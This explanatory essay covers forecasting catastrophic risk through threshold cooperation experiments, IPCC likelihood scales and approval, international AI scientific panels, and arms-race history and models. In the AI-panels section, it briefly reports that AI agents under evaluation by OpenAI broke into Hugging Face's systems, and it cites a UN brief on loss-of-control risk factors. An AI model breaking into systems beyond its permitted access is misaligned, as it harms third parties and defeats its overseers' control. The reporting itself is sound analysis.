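Groups facing the range from 100 to 200 contributed 77 chips on average. Purely selfish players would have contributed nothing, because while the total is below 100, even a cheap chip costs its buyer €0.10 and returns only €0.05. Many players were willing to lose a few cents for the group but not several euros. About a third gave exactly ten chips, the number of cheap chips they could buy, and slightly fewer gave none.

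### How narrow the range has to be

The same sum gives the precision that a forecast needs. If the range is W chips wide, one more chip cuts the chance of catastrophe by 1/W. An expensive chip then pays for itself if

€15 ÷ W + €0.05 ≥ €1,

which means that W can be at most about 15.8 chips. Barrett and Dannenberg (2014), in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, checked this prediction by comparing five ranges, all centred on 150. They report 500 students, though their results for the known threshold and the widest range match those from 2012 so closely that they appear to come from the same groups.

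| Threshold | Value of a €1 chip to its buyer | Groups certain to avoid catastrophe | Players who kept their pledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | €15.05 (for the 150th chip) | 8 of 10 | 98% |
| 145–155 | €1.55 | 4 of 10 | 80% |
| 140–160 | €0.80 | 0 of 10 | 55% |
| 135–165 | €0.55 | 0 of 10 | 46% |
| 100–200 | €0.20 | 0 of 10 | 18% |

When the range was 140–160 chips, every group suffered a catastrophe. When it was 145–155, the six groups that were not certain to escape still had at least a 30% chance of doing so. Research that narrowed the range from 100 chips to 20 would therefore have made players somewhat more honest but no safer, while narrowing it further to 10 would have saved many of them. Funders who judged the research by its effect on behaviour might have stopped paying for it just before it became useful.

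The limit of 15.8 chips depends on the payoffs the researchers chose. If the loss had been more than €95 instead of €15, an expensive chip would have paid for itself even across the range from 100 to 200. The loss from an existential catastrophe may be enormous compared with the cost of prevention, so people might cooperate under much wider uncertainty than they did in Magdeburg.

Barrett considers the extreme case of a country that regards the possible loss as unlimited. Such a country would do everything it could to prevent the loss, whether or not others joined in. He sets this case aside, citing the economist Kenneth Arrow's objection that it would require people to put an infinite value on their own lives, which nobody does in practice. Decision-makers act on their own view of how large the loss would be, and a government that cares mostly about the next few years may judge the loss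 from human extinction to be smaller than a philosopher would.

### When nobody knows the odds

Players in Magdeburg knew that every threshold in the range was equally likely, but forecasters of existential risk seldom know that much. Dannenberg and colleagues therefore compared a known threshold with two kinds of unknown threshold. In each condition, ten groups of six students played a ten-round game like Milinski's.

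In one version, the threshold was equally likely to be any of 13 amounts from €0 to €240. In the other, which the researchers call ambiguous, players knew the 13 amounts but not how likely each one was. A student in another room divided 52 balls among the amounts however he or she liked, without knowing what the balls were for. Not even the researchers knew the odds until the end of the session, when someone drew a ball to set the threshold.

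Groups paid €121 on average when they knew the threshold, €101 when they knew only the odds and €83 when they knew neither. All ten groups that knew the threshold reached €120, compared with two that knew only the odds and none that knew neither.

These counts make the groups that knew the odds look worse than they were. The more a player has already paid, the less money is left to protect, so it does not make sense to pay for complete safety. The best total for such a group was €100, which protected it against six of the 13 possible thresholds, and the groups paid almost exactly that on average. Selfish players would have paid no more than €40 in total. The groups that knew the odds therefore cooperated a good deal, but they still ran a high risk of catastrophe, mainly because safety cost too much.

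Ambiguity seems to have made the groups do worse, but the evidence is weak. The gap between €101 and €83 comes from only ten groups of each kind, and it is not statistically significant once the researchers control for how each group began. If the effect is real, forecasters could help a little by turning an ambiguous danger into one with known odds. They would help far more by locating the threshold.

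Under ambiguity, players' first-round payments predicted their later payments well, but the totals they initially proposed did not. The least generous group paid €6 in the first round and €26 by the end, while the most generous paid €14 and €118. Dannenberg and colleagues think that early payments showed commitment because they cost players money. Generous people would also pay a lot throughout without any such signal, but the players' own accounts support the researchers' view. Under ambiguity, 40% said they had paid less than planned because others had paid little, compared with 3% of those who knew the threshold.

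Climate researchers disagree about whether invoking tipping points in public debate helps prompt action. *‘Tipping points’ confuse and can distract from urgent climate action* (2024) argues that deep uncertainty makes them ineffective for prompting action or setting goals. In contrast, the psychologist Mark Hurlstone and colleagues cite an experiment in which groups cooperated more with an uncertain threshold than with no threshold. Both views could be right, since an uncertain threshold may increase cooperation, but not by enough.

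### Warnings that arrive halfway

Forecasts tend to improve as a danger approaches, so people may start with a wide range and narrow it later. Hurlstone, White and Newell (2025), in *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*, simulated this in a ten-round game. They recruited 240 people on an Australian campus, gave them $40 each and put them in groups of six. Ten groups knew that the threshold was $120. The other 30 knew only that it lay between $0 and $240. After the fifth round, the researchers gave 20 of these 30 groups an unexpected warning that narrowed the range by either 70% or 90%.

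| What the group knew about the threshold | Average total paid | Average chance of avoiding catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| $120 from the start | $119 | 90% |
| $0–$240 throughout | $101 | 42% |
| $0–$240, then $84–$156 (a 70% cut) | $109 | 38% |
| $0–$240, then $108–$132 (a 90% cut) | $124 | 61% |

Cutting the uncertainty by 70% had no detectable effect, but cutting it by 90% restored payments to the level of the groups that had known the threshold all along. This agrees with the poker-chip results, even though the players could now watch one another over many rounds and received the better forecast late.

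The precise warning increased payments more than it improved safety. The rise from 42% to 61% was too small to rule out chance with only ten groups of each kind. Groups tended to aim for $120, the middle of the new range, which left a 50% chance of catastrophe. Another $2 from each player would have brought the total to $132 and removed the danger, but only two of the ten groups paid that much.

In *Sensitivity of collective action to early-warning signals of shifting climate tipping points* (2026), Hurlstone, White and Newell tested warnings that bring bad news by moving the threshold closer. Their 750 online volunteers played in groups of five, with 25 groups in each version. Each player had 40 tokens, worth £0.50 apiece, and lost 90% of any they had left if the group missed the threshold. Some groups started out knowing only that the threshold lay between 50 and 150 tokens, and learned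 halfway through that it lay between 135 and 165, or between 145 and 155.

Both warnings raised payments sharply. All 25 groups with the more precise warning paid at least 100 tokens, the middle of the old range, compared with 20 of the 25 that received no warning. But only nine of them reached 150, the middle of the new range. Of the groups that had faced a range of 100 to 200 from the start, seven reached 150, so the warning gave no reliable advantage. The warning also left little time to adjust, because a group on course for exactly 100 tokens had paid 50 by the halfway point and could reach 150 only if all five players paid the maximum in every remaining round.

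The 2026 study did not find the usual drop in contributions under uncertainty when the threshold was low. Groups that knew only that the threshold was between 50 and 150 tokens contributed about as much as groups that knew it was 100. Hurlstone and colleagues suggest this was because the range was narrower than in earlier games with many rounds. By their calculation, a group seeking the best joint result in that range should have contributed about 119 tokens, more than under certainty, because the extra contributions reduced the risk enough to be worthwhile. If they are right, uncertainty does not always weaken cooperation. Its effect depends on how much each contribution reduces the risk and whether players pursue the group's interest or their own.

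Knowing the threshold did not always lead groups to cooperate either. When the researchers set it at 150 tokens, only 16 of 25 groups reached it. Each player had to contribute 30 tokens and kept 10, whereas a player in a group that contributed nothing would have kept 4. At the lower threshold of 100, which every group reached, players kept 20 and would have kept 4 if nobody had contributed. Players therefore had much less to gain from trusting one another at the higher threshold.

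### From the laboratory to governments

The stakes in these games are small. The students in the ambiguity experiment earned about €15 on average, and an online volunteer could win at most £20. People might behave better if their country's survival were at stake, or they might be more afraid of being cheated. Experiments can't settle this because they can't create stakes that high.

The players also didn't have to answer to anyone, whereas a minister who agrees to a costly limit has to face voters and the industries that will pay for it. *Extortionate strategies dominate the climate change game* (Milinski, 2015) came a little closer to this by dividing 18 players into six "countries" of three, but three volunteers are a poor substitute for an electorate. In most of the games, players were also equally rich. Hurlstone and colleagues describe an exception in which three poor players had to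 pay the maximum in the opening rounds while three rich players paid nothing. The rich players continued to pay less when they could choose, and groups did much better once players could make pledges.

These games also lacked rivalry, since no player gained an advantage when another held back, unlike players in experiments where they race each other. Players could not dispute the odds, because they knew how the experimenters would draw the threshold. Both features probably make cooperation easier in the laboratory than between hostile governments. But governments have other advantages, including years to negotiate and binding treaties.

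The results somewhat resemble real negotiations. Barrett and Dannenberg point to the Copenhagen Accord of 2009, in which countries recognised a limit of 2°C for global warming and then pledged cuts far too small to meet it. Their groups with an unknown threshold proposed more than they pledged and pledged more than they gave. But domestic politics could produce the same pattern even if scientists knew the threshold exactly.

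The success rates therefore cannot be applied to governments, and Hurlstone and colleagues warn that matching the numbers in such games to the real climate is extremely difficult. The calculation for a single chip is a better guide. Whenever one party's restraint requires a sacrifice from that party and reduces the danger only slightly, most of the benefit goes to others, even if everyone agrees on the probabilities.

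### Treaties that change the payoffs

If scientists cannot locate the threshold, governments can create another reason to cooperate. In the poker-chip experiment, when the range of possible thresholds was widest, a player lost €0.80 by buying an expensive chip. A penalty of more than €0.80 for each chip not bought would have made it worthwhile for a player to buy every chip once the others had done so, even with no better forecast of the threshold.

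Barrett and Dannenberg give two examples of treaties that worked in this way. Both created incentives that work even if nobody knows where the danger begins. The Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer, bans members from trading certain ozone-destroying chemicals with non-members. Once enough countries had joined, a country lost more by staying outside than it gained by avoiding the treaty's limits. MARPOL, a treaty against pollution from ships, relied on a technical standard for oil tankers. Coastal states could bar tankers that did not meet the standard from their ports, so it became more valuable to each country as others adopted it.

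Publicity alone seems to have less effect. Under the Paris climate agreement, countries choose their own pledges and then review one another's progress. Inside Climate News' *Why the Paris Climate Agreement Might be Doomed to Fail* recounts that Barrett designed a poker-chip game to test how well this might work before countries signed the agreement in 2015. Barrett (2016) reported that such reviews led players to set higher targets and pledge more, but not to contribute more.

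Trade penalties carry risks because the countries they hit can retaliate. Barrett and Dannenberg (2019), in *Coercive Trade Agreements for Supplying Global Public Goods*, show that if retaliation is possible, linking trade to a shared goal produces a coordination game at best. If too few countries join, those that do may lose some of their trade and still miss the goal.

A laboratory experiment tested two ways of linking trade to the shared goal. In one, a single player could impose the link on the whole group. The other required a majority large enough to make joining worthwhile for everyone else. Groups tried to make the link less often under the majority rule, but they coordinated more reliably and players were better off overall. The majority rule helped most when the gains from trade were small compared with the gains from the shared goal.

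Governments would also have to be willing to carry out the penalties. Barrett (2008) warned in *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement* that trade restrictions strong enough to work might lack credibility and legitimacy. A country that cuts off trade also hurts its own exporters, so the country it threatens may reasonably doubt the threat.

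## The climate panel: governments approving statements of likelihood

Climate negotiators have had a common account of the danger for decades. It comes from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which the United Nations set up in 1988. The IPCC has about 195 member governments and has assessed the research on climate change six times. Hundreds of scientists write each assessment, and the governments then approve its summary. No other body has tried for so long to give rival governments one set of probabilities.

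### A scale for likelihood and another for confidence

The panel's authors attach fixed meanings to ten terms:

| Term | Probability |
|---|---|
| Virtually certain | 99–100% |
| Extremely likely | 95–100% |
| Very likely | 90–100% |
| Likely | 66–100% |
| More likely than not | above 50% |
| About as likely as not | 33–66% |
| Unlikely | 0–33% |
| Very unlikely | 0–10% |
| Extremely unlikely | 0–5% |
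| Exceptionally unlikely | 0–1% |

The ranges overlap, so an event with a 97% chance is "likely" as well as "extremely likely". Authors are supposed to choose the most precise term that the evidence supports.

The panel's likelihood scale is too coarse for existential risk. Its lowest term covers both a 1 in 100 chance and a 1 in a million chance, though a government might spend heavily to reduce the first risk and ignore the second.

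Authors also rate their confidence in a finding, from very low to very high, according to the quality of the evidence and how far experts agree. This scale addresses the possibility that the analysis behind a probability is itself wrong, a separate problem that Bostrom raised about one-in-a-million estimates. Low confidence does not mean improbable. If few researchers have studied hail in a region, the authors may have low confidence in any projection of it, but hailstorms may still become more common there.

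Readers often misunderstand the likelihood terms. The psychologist David Budescu and colleagues gave 223 volunteers sentences from the panel's 2007 report and asked what probabilities the authors had in mind. More than a quarter took "very likely" to mean less than 70%, and giving readers the official definitions did not solve the problem. In 2014 Budescu and colleagues reported similar results from 24 countries and 17 languages. Readers took the terms to mean probabilities closer to 50% than the authors intended, so they underestimated likely dangers and overestimated unlikely ones. Their interpretations were more accurate when the sentence included the numbers, as in "very likely (greater than 90%)". Intelligence agencies have had the same trouble.

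Fixed definitions have therefore not cured the vagueness of words. Printing the range every time would help, and it would cost almost nothing.

### How governments approve a summary

Governments accept the thousands of pages of an assessment as a whole, without editing them, but they approve the short summary for policymakers line by line. Scientists draft the summary, and governments send in written comments. Delegates then meet the authors for about a week and go through each sentence on a screen. Any delegation can object to a sentence, which passes only when no objections remain. The authors can refuse a change that contradicts the underlying chapters.

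The panel's conclusions have grown stronger under this procedure. In 2001 governments approved a statement that greenhouse gases had "likely" caused most of the warming of the previous 50 years. They rated a similar statement about human influence "very likely" in 2007 and "extremely likely" in 2013. In 2021 they dropped the probability and called it "unequivocal" that humans had warmed the planet. Saudi Arabia, a large oil exporter, was among the governments that approved these statements.

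A government that has approved a finding cannot easily dismiss it later as the opinion of foreign scientists. Because rival governments approve findings together, each also knows that the others accepted them.

But approval doesn't bind governments permanently. Digital Journal's *Nations allege 'attacks' on science at key climate talks* (2026) reports that some countries at climate talks in June 2026 accused a "small group of fossil fuels interests" of attacking the science. The United States had gone further in January, when President Trump ordered its withdrawal from the panel.

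### What approval costs

*A multistage crucible of revision and approval shapes IPCC policymaker summaries* (2016), by Katharine Mach and colleagues, compares drafts with approved texts. Summaries usually grew during government review and approval, by 17% to 53% in recent assessments, as delegates asked for more examples and qualifications. They shrank where governments could not agree on politically sensitive subjects.

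One of those exceptions came in Berlin in 2014, during approval of the summary on cutting emissions. The economist Robert Stavins, who had helped lead the chapter on international cooperation, complained that governments had removed almost 75% of the text in the corresponding section of the summary. Any passage that made even one government uncomfortable had to be removed. Governments also deleted figures that grouped countries' emissions by income, which could have affected who was expected to pay for emissions cuts. The full chapters kept the material, but ministers seldom read them.

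So government approval seems to have damaged statements about the climate less than statements about what governments should do or who is responsible. A panel on existential risk that had to approve estimates of the danger from particular countries' laboratories would be dealing with the second kind of statement.

Scientists can also be too cautious without any influence from governments. Brysse, Oreskes and colleagues (2013), in *Climate change prediction: Erring on the side of least drama?*, argue that climate scientists fear the embarrassment of a false alarm more than that of an underestimate. Their best example is sea level. In 2012 Stefan Rahmstorf and colleagues found that the sea had risen about 3.2 mm a year since 1993, while the best estimate in the panel's projections was 2.0 mm. The 2007 report projected a rise of 18–59 cm by the end of the century. Its authors left any future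 acceleration in the flow of ice into the sea out of that range because they thought they understood it too poorly to estimate.

The same study found that temperatures had followed the projections closely, so the panel does not understate everything. But leaving out what nobody can quantify is a dangerous habit when assessing catastrophes, because they may well come from the least understood processes.

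Consensus also lets a few governments delay a forecast. The panel's seventh assessment could inform the "global stocktake" of 2028, when countries review their progress under the Paris Agreement. According to Carbon Brief's *Q&A* (2026), India, Kenya, Russia and Saudi Arabia have been among the loudest in asking for the reports on impacts and on cutting emissions to come out after the stocktake. In October 2026, governments failed for the sixth meeting in a row to agree on a timetable.

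The governments that want more time have a reasonable argument. The panel chose its authors only in August 2025, so a 2028 deadline would leave them less than three years (Bomzan, 2026, *Suspended 65th session of the IPCC to resume in December*). Opponents of that deadline also say that fitting the science to a diplomatic calendar politicises it. But a delay would also suit any government that prefers a stocktake without new evidence.

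The dispute nearly left the panel without a budget for 2027. Carbon Brief's *IPCC 'agrees' 2027 budget, but defers AR7 timeline talks* (2026) reports that governments agreed to one on 4 December 2026 and put off talks on the timetable until March. Jim Skea, the panel's chair, had warned that publishing in time for the stocktake required a decision before the end of 2026.

### Warnings that defeat themselves

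A forecast can look wrong because people acted on it. Suppose forecasters warn of 50 separate dangers, each with a 20% chance of ending in disaster, and governments take precautions that cut each chance to 2%. About one disaster will follow instead of ten. The forecasters will look like alarmists, although their warnings were sound.

Something like this may have happened with the year 2000 computer bug. Companies and governments spent billions on repairs, little went wrong, and many people concluded that experts had exaggerated the danger. Others think the repairs worked. Countries that did much less also had few problems, which supports the view that the danger was exaggerated, but nobody can observe what would have happened without the repairs.

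Self-defeating forecasts also create a problem before anything happens, because there may be no correct number to publish. Take one of these dangers and suppose governments will act only if the forecast is above 10%:

- If forecasters publish 20%, governments act and the true chance is 2%.
- If forecasters publish 2%, governments do nothing and the true chance is 20%.

Any other figure fails in the same way. The economists Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani showed in 1954 that a forecast can allow for its own effect if people's response changes smoothly with the forecast rather than in a sudden jump. Suppose the danger is 20% without precautions, and each percentage point in the forecast leads to precautions that cut it by one point. A forecast of 10% then lowers the danger to 10%, so the forecast is correct. But it already assumes that people will take the precautions, so it is a poor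 guide to whether they should.

Conditional forecasts avoid the problem. Forecasters can say that the chance of disaster is 20% if governments do nothing and 2% if they act, and both statements remain true whatever governments decide. The climate panel works in this way. Its authors do not predict how much the world will warm. They project how much it would warm under each of several paths for emissions. The 2021 report gave these figures for the end of this century, compared with the late nineteenth century:

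| Future emissions | Best estimate of warming | Very likely range |
|---|---|---|
| Very low | 1.4°C | 1.0–1.8°C |
| Low | 1.8°C | 1.3–2.4°C |
| Intermediate | 2.7°C | 2.1–3.5°C |
| High | 3.6°C | 2.8–4.6°C |
| Very high | 4.4°C | 3.3–5.7°C |

If governments cut emissions sharply and the world warms by 1.8°C, that would not show that the panel's projection of 4.4°C under high emissions was wrong. The table also shows governments roughly how much warming they would avoid by cutting emissions, which a single forecast would not.

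The panel gives no probabilities for the emission paths, since emissions depend on the choices of the governments it advises. The climatologist Stephen Schneider objected in 2001 that officials would then make up their own probabilities. Something similar happened among researchers and journalists. In 2020 Zeke Hausfather and Glen Peters complained that many of them were presenting the highest path as what would happen without new policies, although it had become increasingly implausible.

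Researchers can partly score conditional forecasts afterwards. Hausfather and colleagues compared 17 projections of global temperature, published between 1970 and 2007, with what happened. Ten matched the observed warming, and 14 did once the researchers allowed for errors in the modellers' assumptions about emissions and other influences on the climate. James Hansen's well-known 1988 projection was too warm largely because he expected more methane and more of the chemicals that the Montreal Protocol went on to restrict, and much less because of errors in his climate model.

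This check works because the same physics applies at every level of emissions. If a model correctly predicts the effect of moderate emissions, that is some reason to trust its predictions for high emissions. Forecasters who estimate the chance of catastrophe with and without an AI treaty have no comparable model linking the two cases, so accuracy in one case would be little reason to trust their estimates in the other.

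### Agreement on the science, but not enough cuts

Under the Paris Agreement, governments aim to keep warming well below 2°C and to try for 1.5°C. The UN Environment Programme compares their pledges with that goal every year. It concluded in October 2026 that the world can no longer avoid a substantial breach of 1.5°C. Its remaining hope is a path that has a 66% chance of limiting peak warming to 1.7–1.8°C and about a 50% chance of returning to 1.5°C by 2100. Desdemona Despair's *UN Emissions Gap Report* (2026) reprints its figures for the cuts that this path requires, compared with emissions in 2025:

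| By | Cut needed | Cut if countries carry out their new pledges |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 18% | 5–8% |
| 2035 | 45% | 11–15% |

The pledges would therefore deliver at most a third of the cut needed by 2035. They put the world on course for 2.6°C of warming this century, according to Al-Monitor's *World falling 'dangerously short' on climate action* (2026), and current policies lead to 2.8°C.

The panel's work may still have helped, despite the shortfall. The UN programme finds evidence that climate policies have reduced emissions, and solar and wind power have grown faster than even the most optimistic forecasts. *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (Bommasani, 2025) credits the panel itself with materially improving climate outcomes. It is hard to know how much credit the panel deserves. Its assessments preceded the Kyoto and Paris treaties, but so did cheaper technology,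 public protest and severe weather.

Governments approved the science but then pledged too little. This fits the threshold experiments, in which people who knew the odds still left the expensive contributions to others.

### Two panels on AI

In 2024 a group of UN experts proposed a scientific body on AI modeled on the climate panel, as The Star reported in *AI development cannot be left to market whim, UN experts warn* (2024). Two bodies now do part of what the experts proposed, and the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio has a leading role in both.

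The first produces the International AI Safety Report, which grew out of a 2023 summit in Britain. More than 30 countries and international organisations nominated representatives to an advisory panel, but the representatives gave "technical feedback only" (Bengio, 2026, *International AI Safety Report 2026*). The countries include China, India and Saudi Arabia, according to IISD's *Expert report identifies AI risks, recommends solutions*. The United States declined to back the 2026 edition.

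The second body is the United Nations' Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. The General Assembly created it in August 2025 and appointed its 40 members the following February. China, Russia and European allies of the United States voted for the appointments, which passed by 117 votes to 2. The United States and Paraguay voted against, according to Euronews' *UN creates first global AI safety panel as tech insiders sound alarm* (2026). Two American scientists still sit on the panel in a personal capacity, as do two Chinese scientists.

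| | Climate panel | AI Safety Report | UN panel on AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who writes | Scientists whom governments and other bodies nominate | Independent experts | 40 experts whom the General Assembly appointed |
| Role of governments | Approve the summary line by line | Nominate advisers, who comment | No approval |
| Usual interval | 6–7 years | About a year | A year, with shorter briefs in between |

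Neither AI body has given governments a probability of catastrophe to share. The 2025 edition of the AI Safety Report described some experts as thinking it implausible that humans would lose control of AI, some as thinking it likely, and others as seeing a "modest-likelihood risk" that deserved attention because of its severity, according to e-mc2.gr's *What International AI Safety report says on jobs, climate, cyberwar and more*. This description is honest, but a government could use it to support almost any policy.

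The UN panel published its first findings in July 2026. Its *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) warns that the gap between AI's abilities and the methods for managing its risks "may lead to catastrophic outcomes", but gives no probability for them. Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026) quotes Bengio, who co-chairs the panel, as saying that science cannot currently guarantee that AI will not cause catastrophic harm. His statement would be true whether the risk were 50% or one in 10,000.

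The panel is willing to cite numerical forecasts in some areas. On the economy, it cites a survey of economists, AI researchers and superforecasters whose median estimate was that AI would raise American productivity growth to about 1.2% a year by 2030. It reports no similar survey about catastrophe. On engineered pandemics, it concludes that AI is lowering the expertise an attacker needs, but that the extent of the risk is poorly understood by scientists.

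The panel deals with disagreement mainly through a disclaimer that its text represents a "broad consensus" and that no member has to endorse every point. Readers therefore cannot tell whether all 40 members supported a particular warning or only most of them. The climate panel's confidence scale would help, because it requires authors to state how far experts agree on each important finding.

A more recent brief, the United Nations' *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), is just as careful. In the summer of 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The panel examined the incident in September and found that a misaligned goal, the ability to pursue it and an environment that allowed it were all present outside a laboratory. The brief does not predict a severe loss of control, but it does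 not treat the uncertainty as reassuring either.

Qiao, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2026) are similarly cautious in *Frontier AI Safety and Governance*, a World Internet Conference report whose contributors include Alibaba, Baidu and Huawei. They consider the conditions that could trigger catastrophic and existential risks "insufficiently understood", but recommend that developers set capability thresholds in advance, much as the space agencies did for asteroids. The report does not represent any country's position.

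There are good reasons to avoid a single number. When expert opinion runs from "implausible" to "likely", an average would hide the disagreement, and an early figure that proved badly wrong could discredit a new institution. But the panel could publish the spread of its members' estimates and make them conditional, as the climate panel does. Members might estimate the chance of a severe loss of control by 2035 if companies keep their present safeguards, and the chance if outside inspectors can stop a release. Governments would then see where experts disagree and whether the disagreement affects what governments should do. The United Nations (2026) expects the panel's first comprehensive report in 2027.

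Government approval would be harder to copy. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* reports that developing countries wanted governments to have some say in how the panel works, while richer countries opposed any channel for political influence. Tony Oweke, who wrote the article and had negotiated for the developing countries, describes a trade-off between credibility with scientists and legitimacy with governments. The richer countries largely prevailed. The panel can publish within months, which suits a fast-changing technology, and governments can't delete paragraphs from its reports. But they remain free to ignore its findings because they haven't accepted them.

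Line-by-line approval would also achieve little without the United States. According to the UN panel, the United States has 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest known AI clusters, and China has 15%. An estimate that both governments accepted would matter more than one signed by the other 190 or so. The General Assembly has also barred the panel from examining military uses of AI, where the two countries have the strongest reasons to race.

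## Arms and technology races: estimates of danger and of a rival's progress

Governments racing to build a weapon have to estimate how dangerous the technology is and how far their rival has got with it. If both conclude that it is very dangerous, each has a reason to slow down. Estimates of a rival's progress can either slow the race or speed it up, because a state that learns it is far behind may give up, but two states that learn they are level may both hurry.

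The physicists in the American-led Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bomb, judged one of its dangers correctly but overestimated Germany's progress toward a bomb. Edward Teller worried that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere and end life on Earth. The team calculated that this was very unlikely, though some of them stayed anxious until the first test in July 1945. Fear that Germany would get the bomb first drove the project, but Germany never came close. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races*, quote Albert Einstein as saying later that he "would have done nothing for the bomb" if he had known that the Germans would fail.

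With better intelligence, the project might have lost some of its early supporters, but it is less clear that the project would have stopped once it was under way. The Americans continued the work after Germany surrendered in May 1945 and tested the bomb two months later.

### The missile gap

In the late 1950s many Americans believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead in intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs), which could carry nuclear warheads to the United States. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, encouraged them by boasting in 1957 that his factories were "turning out missiles like sausages". Declassified estimates show how far the official American numbers then moved:

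| Who made the estimate, and when | Soviet ICBM launchers in 1961 | Soviet ICBM launchers by mid-1963 |
|---|---|---|
| Air Force, 1960 | 200 | 700 |
| CIA, 1960 | 150 | 400 |
| Army and Navy, 1960 | 50 | 200 |
| Joint estimate, June 1961 | 50–100 | |
| Joint estimate, September 1961 | 10–25 | 75–125 |
| Air Force dissent, September 1961 | about 50 | about 250 |

The 1960 figures for 1961 come from the CIA's *Briefing Notes re Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack* (1961). Those for 1963 come from *Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack Through Mid-1965*, an August 1960 estimate that the State Department has since published. At that time, analysts could not positively identify any operational launch site except the known test range, so they relied partly on arguments about what Soviet leaders would want. The Air Force's intelligence chief thought Soviet leaders would want enough missiles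 to dictate terms to the United States or destroy it. His Army counterpart replied that the failure to find launch sites was itself important evidence, and that dismissing it led to "unrealistic over-estimation".

The estimates also suited the services that made them. The Air Force, which ran the American ICBM programme and stood to gain from a larger one, gave the highest figures. The Army and Navy, which competed with it for money, gave the lowest. The declassified estimates do not mention budgets, and there was so little evidence that an honest analyst could have reached any of these numbers. Self-interest can't explain the whole error, because the CIA had no missiles to pay for and still expected 400 Soviet launchers by mid-1963.

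Photographs from the first American spy satellites settled most of the argument over Soviet missile strength in 1961. That summer, estimates of current strength still ranged from "a few" to 125, according to a memorandum in the State Department's records, which described the June figure as "probably too high". In September, the intelligence agencies' *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961) lowered the estimate to 10–25 launchers. Even this seems to have been too high, since Emery-Xu and colleagues report that the Soviet Union had only four ICBMs in 1961, when the United States had 40.

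They suggest that the Soviet Union might have prevented a dangerous race by credibly revealing how few missiles it had. But Khrushchev was bluffing because he had so few, so the government with the most accurate number had a reason to hide it. Correcting the estimate did not end the American build-up either. By 1965, four years after the evidence for the gap had collapsed, the programme it had helped to justify had grown 25-fold, and the United States had produced more than 1,000 ICBMs. American officials still expected the Soviet force to grow, and they might have built even more if they had gone on believing the old figures.

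### A race in which everyone knows the danger

Emery-Xu and colleagues built a mathematical model of two states racing for a powerful but dangerous technology. It has five main quantities:

- Capability, *x*, is the strength in research that a state brings to the race.
- Safety, *s*, is the chance that the technology works without a disaster if that state wins. The state chooses it, anywhere from 0 to 1.
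- Performance is *x* − *s*, because care slows a state down.
- Enmity, *η*, measures how much a state minds losing. Winning safely is worth 1, a disaster is worth 0 to both states, and a rival's safe victory is worth 1 − *η*. At *η* = 1, a state thinks its rival's victory as bad as a disaster.
- Decisiveness, *m*, measures how surely a small lead in performance wins the race. A state with a lead of *d* wins with probability 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−*md*)).

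Take two states that are equally capable and know it. If both choose safety *s*, each wins half the time. Now suppose one of them cuts its safety by a tiny amount, *d*. Its chance of winning rises by *md*/4, and winning instead of losing is worth *ηs*. But in the half of cases where it would have won anyway, the chance of disaster rises by *d*. Neither state wants to change its safety when the gain equals the cost:

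*md* × *ηs* ÷ 4 = *d* ÷ 2

*s* = 2 ÷ (*ηm*), or 1 if this comes to more than 1

With *η* = 1, this gives the following results:

| Decisiveness (*m*) | Chance that a performance lead of 0.2 wins | Safety each state chooses | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 60% | 1 | 0% |
| 4 | 69% | 0.5 | 50% |
| 10 | 88% | 0.2 | 80% |

Emery-Xu and colleagues do not give this formula, but it follows from their assumptions. It also agrees with their result that equally matched states give up safety altogether in the extreme case where any lead guarantees a win.

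Both states in this race have a perfect forecast of the danger. Each knows that a safety level of 0.2 means an 80% chance of disaster, and knows that the other knows it, yet both still run the risk. At *m* = 10, each expects a payoff of 0.1. If they could agree on complete safety, each would still win half the time and so would expect 0.5. As in the prisoners' dilemma, a better estimate of the risk would not help them.

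An estimate of how bad the disaster would be might help more, because it could change enmity (*η*), which this model defines as the loss from a rival's victory divided by the loss from a disaster. If both states came to think a disaster five times as bad as losing, *η* would fall to 0.2 and both would choose complete safety even at *m* = 10. The estimate helps less if only one state changes its mind. Emery-Xu and colleagues suppose that democracies fear disasters more than autocracies do, and find that a democracy still takes less care against an autocracy than against another democracy.

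The model so far assumes that only the winner can cause a disaster. In real races, both sides may run dangerous tests along the way, as with the American satellite launch that failed in December 1957. When the researchers made the risk of disaster depend on the loser's safety too, both states became less careful, because each received only part of the benefit of its own caution.

### Knowing where the rival stands

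In the most decisive kind of race, the state with the better performance always wins. Suppose again that *η* = 1. A state that knows only its own capability then chooses a safety level equal to half that capability, up to a maximum of 1. Weaker states therefore take more risk, while stronger ones can be more careful because they will probably be ahead.

If each state knows both states' capabilities, the leader's safety depends only on the size of its lead. The laggard gets nothing if the leader wins, so it would accept almost any risk to overtake. A leader that is ahead by 0.3 therefore has to cut its safety to 0.3, so that the laggard could overtake only with a safety level below zero. With a lead of 1 or more, the leader can be completely safe.

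| Capabilities of the two states | Chance of disaster if each knows only its own | Chance of disaster if each knows both |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 and 1.5 | 25% | 100% |
| 1.5 and 0.3 | 25% | 0% |

Public knowledge makes a lopsided race safer and a close one more dangerous. As races become less decisive (as *m* falls), the danger from knowing that a race is close shrinks faster than the danger from not knowing. A small cut in safety no longer makes victory nearly certain, so two states that know they are level quickly become more careful. At *m* = 4, their chance of disaster is 50% instead of 100%. States that do not know their rival's position change their behaviour more slowly, and a weak one may keep taking risks because it can't tell that it is hopelessly behind.

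Emery-Xu and colleagues ran a simulation with *η* = 0.9 and capabilities from 0 to 1.44. Public knowledge of capabilities lowered the risk when *m* was below 6 and raised it when *m* was higher. This threshold depends on the simulation's settings, and nobody has a way to measure *m* in a real race.

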